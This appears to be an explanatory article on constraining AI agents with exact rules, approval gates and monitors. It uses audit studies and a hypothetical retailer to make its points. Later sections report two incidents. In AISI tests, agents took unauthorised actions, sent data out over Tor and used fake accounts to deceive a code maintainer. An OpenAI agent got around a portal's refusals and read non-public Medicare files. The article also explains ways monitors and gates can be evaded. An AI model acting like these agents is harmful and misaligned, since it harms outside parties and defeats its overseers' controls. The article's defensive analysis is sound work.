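*Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) uses exact rules to check whether a client could act on a language model's investment advice within fixed limits on cash, permitted shares, concentration and fees. This check comes first, whereas researchers usually judge such advice by its returns or by how closely it matches a reference portfolio.

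The broker in their example charges $2.50 for every $1,000 in an order, or part of $1,000. For an order of a dollars:

fee = $2.50 × (a / 1,000, rounded up)

A client with $900 pays a $2.50 fee for a single order but $5 in fees for two orders of $450, so the check rejects the split. It also rejects any order below $250, because the fee would exceed 1% of the order. Both tests use no randomness and no second model, so anyone with the stored inputs can reproduce the result exactly.

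The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 24 difficult scenarios, three times each, with three versions of the prompt. The share of valid recommendations was:

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60% | 53% |
| With the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| With the fee arithmetic already done | 100% | 99% |

With the basic prompt, all of GPT-5.5's invalid answers broke the fee rules, through 29 costly splits and 18 orders that were too small. Opus 4.8 mostly failed by giving no dollar amounts, in 30 runs. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed at computation rather than judgement. This fits GPT-5.5 well but is less certain for Opus 4.8, because an answer without amounts contains no arithmetic to check.

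Doing the arithmetic in ordinary code removed every error except one, in which Opus 4.8 recommended a share that the client already owned and was not allowed to buy again. A gate with these rules would have stopped that order too, but it would not stop a bad investment that obeys them. The rules also ignore taxes and the gap between buying and selling prices. The study scored stored answers, so it gives no evidence about live trading.

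A precise rule can still be wrong. The researchers' own planning program used to split sums between $625 and $1,000 into two orders, the mistake their check is supposed to catch. They found the fault by running the program on a range of amounts. Their test software also cut off answers that exceeded a length limit and counted them as refusals to answer until the researchers raised the limit.

In one of Barbieri and colleagues' checks, an adviser explaining its choice may cite only facts from a fixed list, and the software rejects any other citation. They describe this as a check on the faithfulness of explanations, but it only catches invented facts. An adviser could cite a genuine fact that had no influence on its choice and still pass.

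Comparing advice with a reference portfolio would have missed many of these faults. The researchers built an artificial adviser that chose the right shares but split its orders. It agreed with the reference more closely than an adviser that followed all the rules, yet 42% of its recommendations were invalid.

### Leaving the choice to a deterministic component

A gate can only accept or reject what the model proposes. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, describes a pipeline in which the language model doesn't make the choice at all. Atkinson works for the company Verificate and developed part of the system. The pipeline decides whether a university student should get a call from a tutor, study material, a reminder, a lighter workload or nothing:

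1. Software converts the student's record into 12 numbers, such as test scores, clicks on course pages and days of lateness.
2. A small trained model scores the five actions, and the software picks the one with the highest score.
3. A language model writes an explanation of the choice.

Atkinson measured how often set-ups based on GPT-4o, an older model, changed their recommendation when asked again about the same student. The paper's tables disagree on the rates, with one giving 2.1% to 11.0% and another giving 0.2% to 2.9%.

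This consistency makes an investigation much easier. If a student complains that she never got a call, an investigator can change her test score, run the small model once and see whether the choice changes, whereas the retailer's engineer needed thousands of runs to measure the effect of one phrase. But the explanation in the third step doesn't help the investigator, because the language model that writes it wasn't used to make the decision.

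Atkinson judged the choices against a rule written for the study, which uses each student's final result as well as earlier behaviour. The small model, which is not given the final result, matched the rule in 93.6% of 8,823 decisions on students it had not been trained on. But it recommended a call from a tutor for only 55% of the students who should have got one. The program would miss the other 45% every time it ran on the same data.

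An earlier version matched the rule only 8.6% of the time on day 14 of the course, because the exported file contained an untrained model. That version was just as deterministic, so an auditor who checked only that repeated runs agreed would have passed it.

The comparison with GPT-4o is harder to interpret. Atkinson reports that on day 56, GPT-4o recommended action for about 73% of students, although the rule called for it for only 30%. It must have been wrong about at least 43% of students, yet the main results table lists its accuracy that day as 89.8%. Atkinson also gave a version of GPT-4o a more cautious prompt with examples, and it matched the rule in 88–94% of cases, so much of the gap may have come from the original prompt.

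All these tests began with clean, structured data. Atkinson intends a language model to extract the numbers from emails and meeting notes in real use, but these tests did not cover that step. If the language model extracts different numbers from the same note on two occasions, the small model may choose different actions. The retailer would face the same problem if its agent listed the candidates for deletion and a fixed program chose among them, because the list could change from run to run.

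### Exact rules and statistical monitors

A rule can identify a command that deletes a table more easily than an email that reveals too much about a customer. For harmful actions that are hard to define in advance, a company can use a statistical monitor, which estimates how likely each action is to be harmful and flags it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The monitor is often another language model that reads the transcript.

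Suppose the retailer's agents take 50,000 actions a month, of which 5 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- expected catches: 5 × 90% = 4.5
- expected false alarms: 49,995 × 1% = about 500

The monitor correctly clears 99% of harmless actions, but only about one in 112 of its alarms is for a harmful action. If its misses are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of catching all five harmful actions. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more harmful actions.

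Alternatively, the retailer could require a person to approve every deletion. Suppose the agents propose 200 deletions a month, and three of the five harmful actions are among them. If each review takes five minutes, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Monitor on all actions | Approval of every deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per month | About 504 | 200 |
| Harmful actions among them | 4 or 5 | 3 |
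| Reviewer time | 42 hours | 17 hours |

A person reviews every harmful deletion under the approval rule, provided that every deletion goes through the approval step. An agent that finds an administrator's password could skip that step by connecting to the database directly, and one that empties a table instead of deleting it might not trigger the rule. The reviewer must also recognise which deletions are harmful. If 90% of harmful deletions reach the reviewer, who refuses 80% of those, the rule stops 72%. The rule doesn't cover the two harmful actions that aren't deletions, so the retailer may want both methods.

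### Reviewers, delay and cost

A reviewer who handles 500 false alarms a month sees about 25 every working day, and may start to approve them out of habit. Atkinson argues, without having measured it, that students may similarly learn to ignore messages from advisers if most are unnecessary. The retailer could measure the habit in its reviewers by occasionally sending them a request for a harmful deletion, set up to run on a copy of the database, and counting how many they approve. After an accident, an approval from a reviewer who had passed the previous 300 requests in a few seconds each would be poor evidence that anybody had judged the action.

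Checks also slow the agent down. In Atkinson's tests, the small model took less than 5 milliseconds to decide, while GPT-4o took about 2.3 seconds with the same data. Checking 50,000 actions a month one by one would add about four minutes of waiting with the small model and 32 hours with GPT-4o. Human approval takes far longer. If the retailer's agent asks for approval at 1am and nobody is on duty, the job stops until morning. A company can limit the delay by holding only actions that are hard to reverse and checking the rest while they run, but then some harmful actions will take effect before the monitor flags them.

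### Harm spread over permitted steps

A gate that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. For example, each of the two $450 orders is above the $250 minimum and acceptable alone. Barbieri and colleagues' check finds the fault only because it adds up the fees for the whole recommendation.

Suppose the retailer lets an agent delete up to 1,000 rows with one command. An agent that deletes 900 rows at a time could empty the customer table without breaking the rule. The gate needs a running total instead. If x_t is the number of rows in command t, it should allow the command only if:

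x_1 + x_2 + … + x_t ≤ 1,000

Rules about sequences of actions are harder to write than rules about single actions. Reading the customer table, saving a file and uploading a file might each be a normal part of an agent's work, but together they could send every customer's address to a stranger. Barbieri and colleagues mention TRAC, a system that checks an agent's conduct over time using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Somebody still has to think of the dangerous sequence first, and an agent can spread the steps over several sessions.

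Refusals should count in such a sequence too. The Infosecurity Magazine piece warns that an agent shouldn't treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route. The retailer's gate could suspend a job after, say, three refusals and alert an engineer, so that the agent can't keep trying until something works.

### How two incidents came to light

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

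On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The other case involved an OpenAI agent researching medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, and that the agent found a way around the blocks. OpenAI discovered the breach in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

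| | AISI's test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity | 25–28 July | 18 June |
| Discovery by the operator | 28 July | By 12 August |
| Next step | AISI stops all runs within an hour of the alert | OpenAI notifies the government on 10 September |

The Infosecurity Magazine piece presents these cases as evidence for the value of monitoring. That may be right, but the two times are not directly comparable, because AISI's hour runs from the alert to containment, while the twelve weeks run from the breach to notification. AISI's agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and the most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* (2026). AISI writes that general monitoring caught the traffic "after the fact", and that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour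 sooner.

The two agents also differed in how easy they were to notice. Tor traffic is unusual, whereas an agent researching medical spending has a good reason to visit a medical statistics portal. AISI had 122 runs to examine, while OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much time live monitoring saves.

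Faster detection would have removed only part of the delay in Australia. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, so about four of the twelve weeks passed after it knew about the breach. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The government will also investigate why its own systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

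In AISI's case, the last barrier was a maintainer, who had to approve any change to the software project. The agent tried to get that approval by deception. One of its fake accounts claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review. The maintainer still refused the change, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Reviewers at a company are open to the same pressure, which is another reason for the gate to show them facts from the database as well as the agent's case for the deletion.

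Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of its tests and changed how it designs them. It was then able to resume most of its evaluations.

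### Monitoring chains of thought

AISI's alert came from network traffic, so it could come only after data had started leaving. A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought might find a plan before the agent acts on it. Such a monitor could have paused the Hugging Face attacker that decided to continue because its peers were continuing.

OpenAI plans to monitor its models' chains of thought, but it has reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing or about to do. If it falls, the monitor misses more harmful actions or raises more false alarms.

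Like any other monitor, this kind raises false alarms, and the chain of thought it reads can omit whatever influenced the action. It also works best when the agent writes down something that looks wrong. A monitor looking for deception or broken rules would probably not have flagged the retailer's agent, which wrote only about columns and free space. A gate with the 90-day rule would have blocked the command, because the shop's programs were using the table that night.
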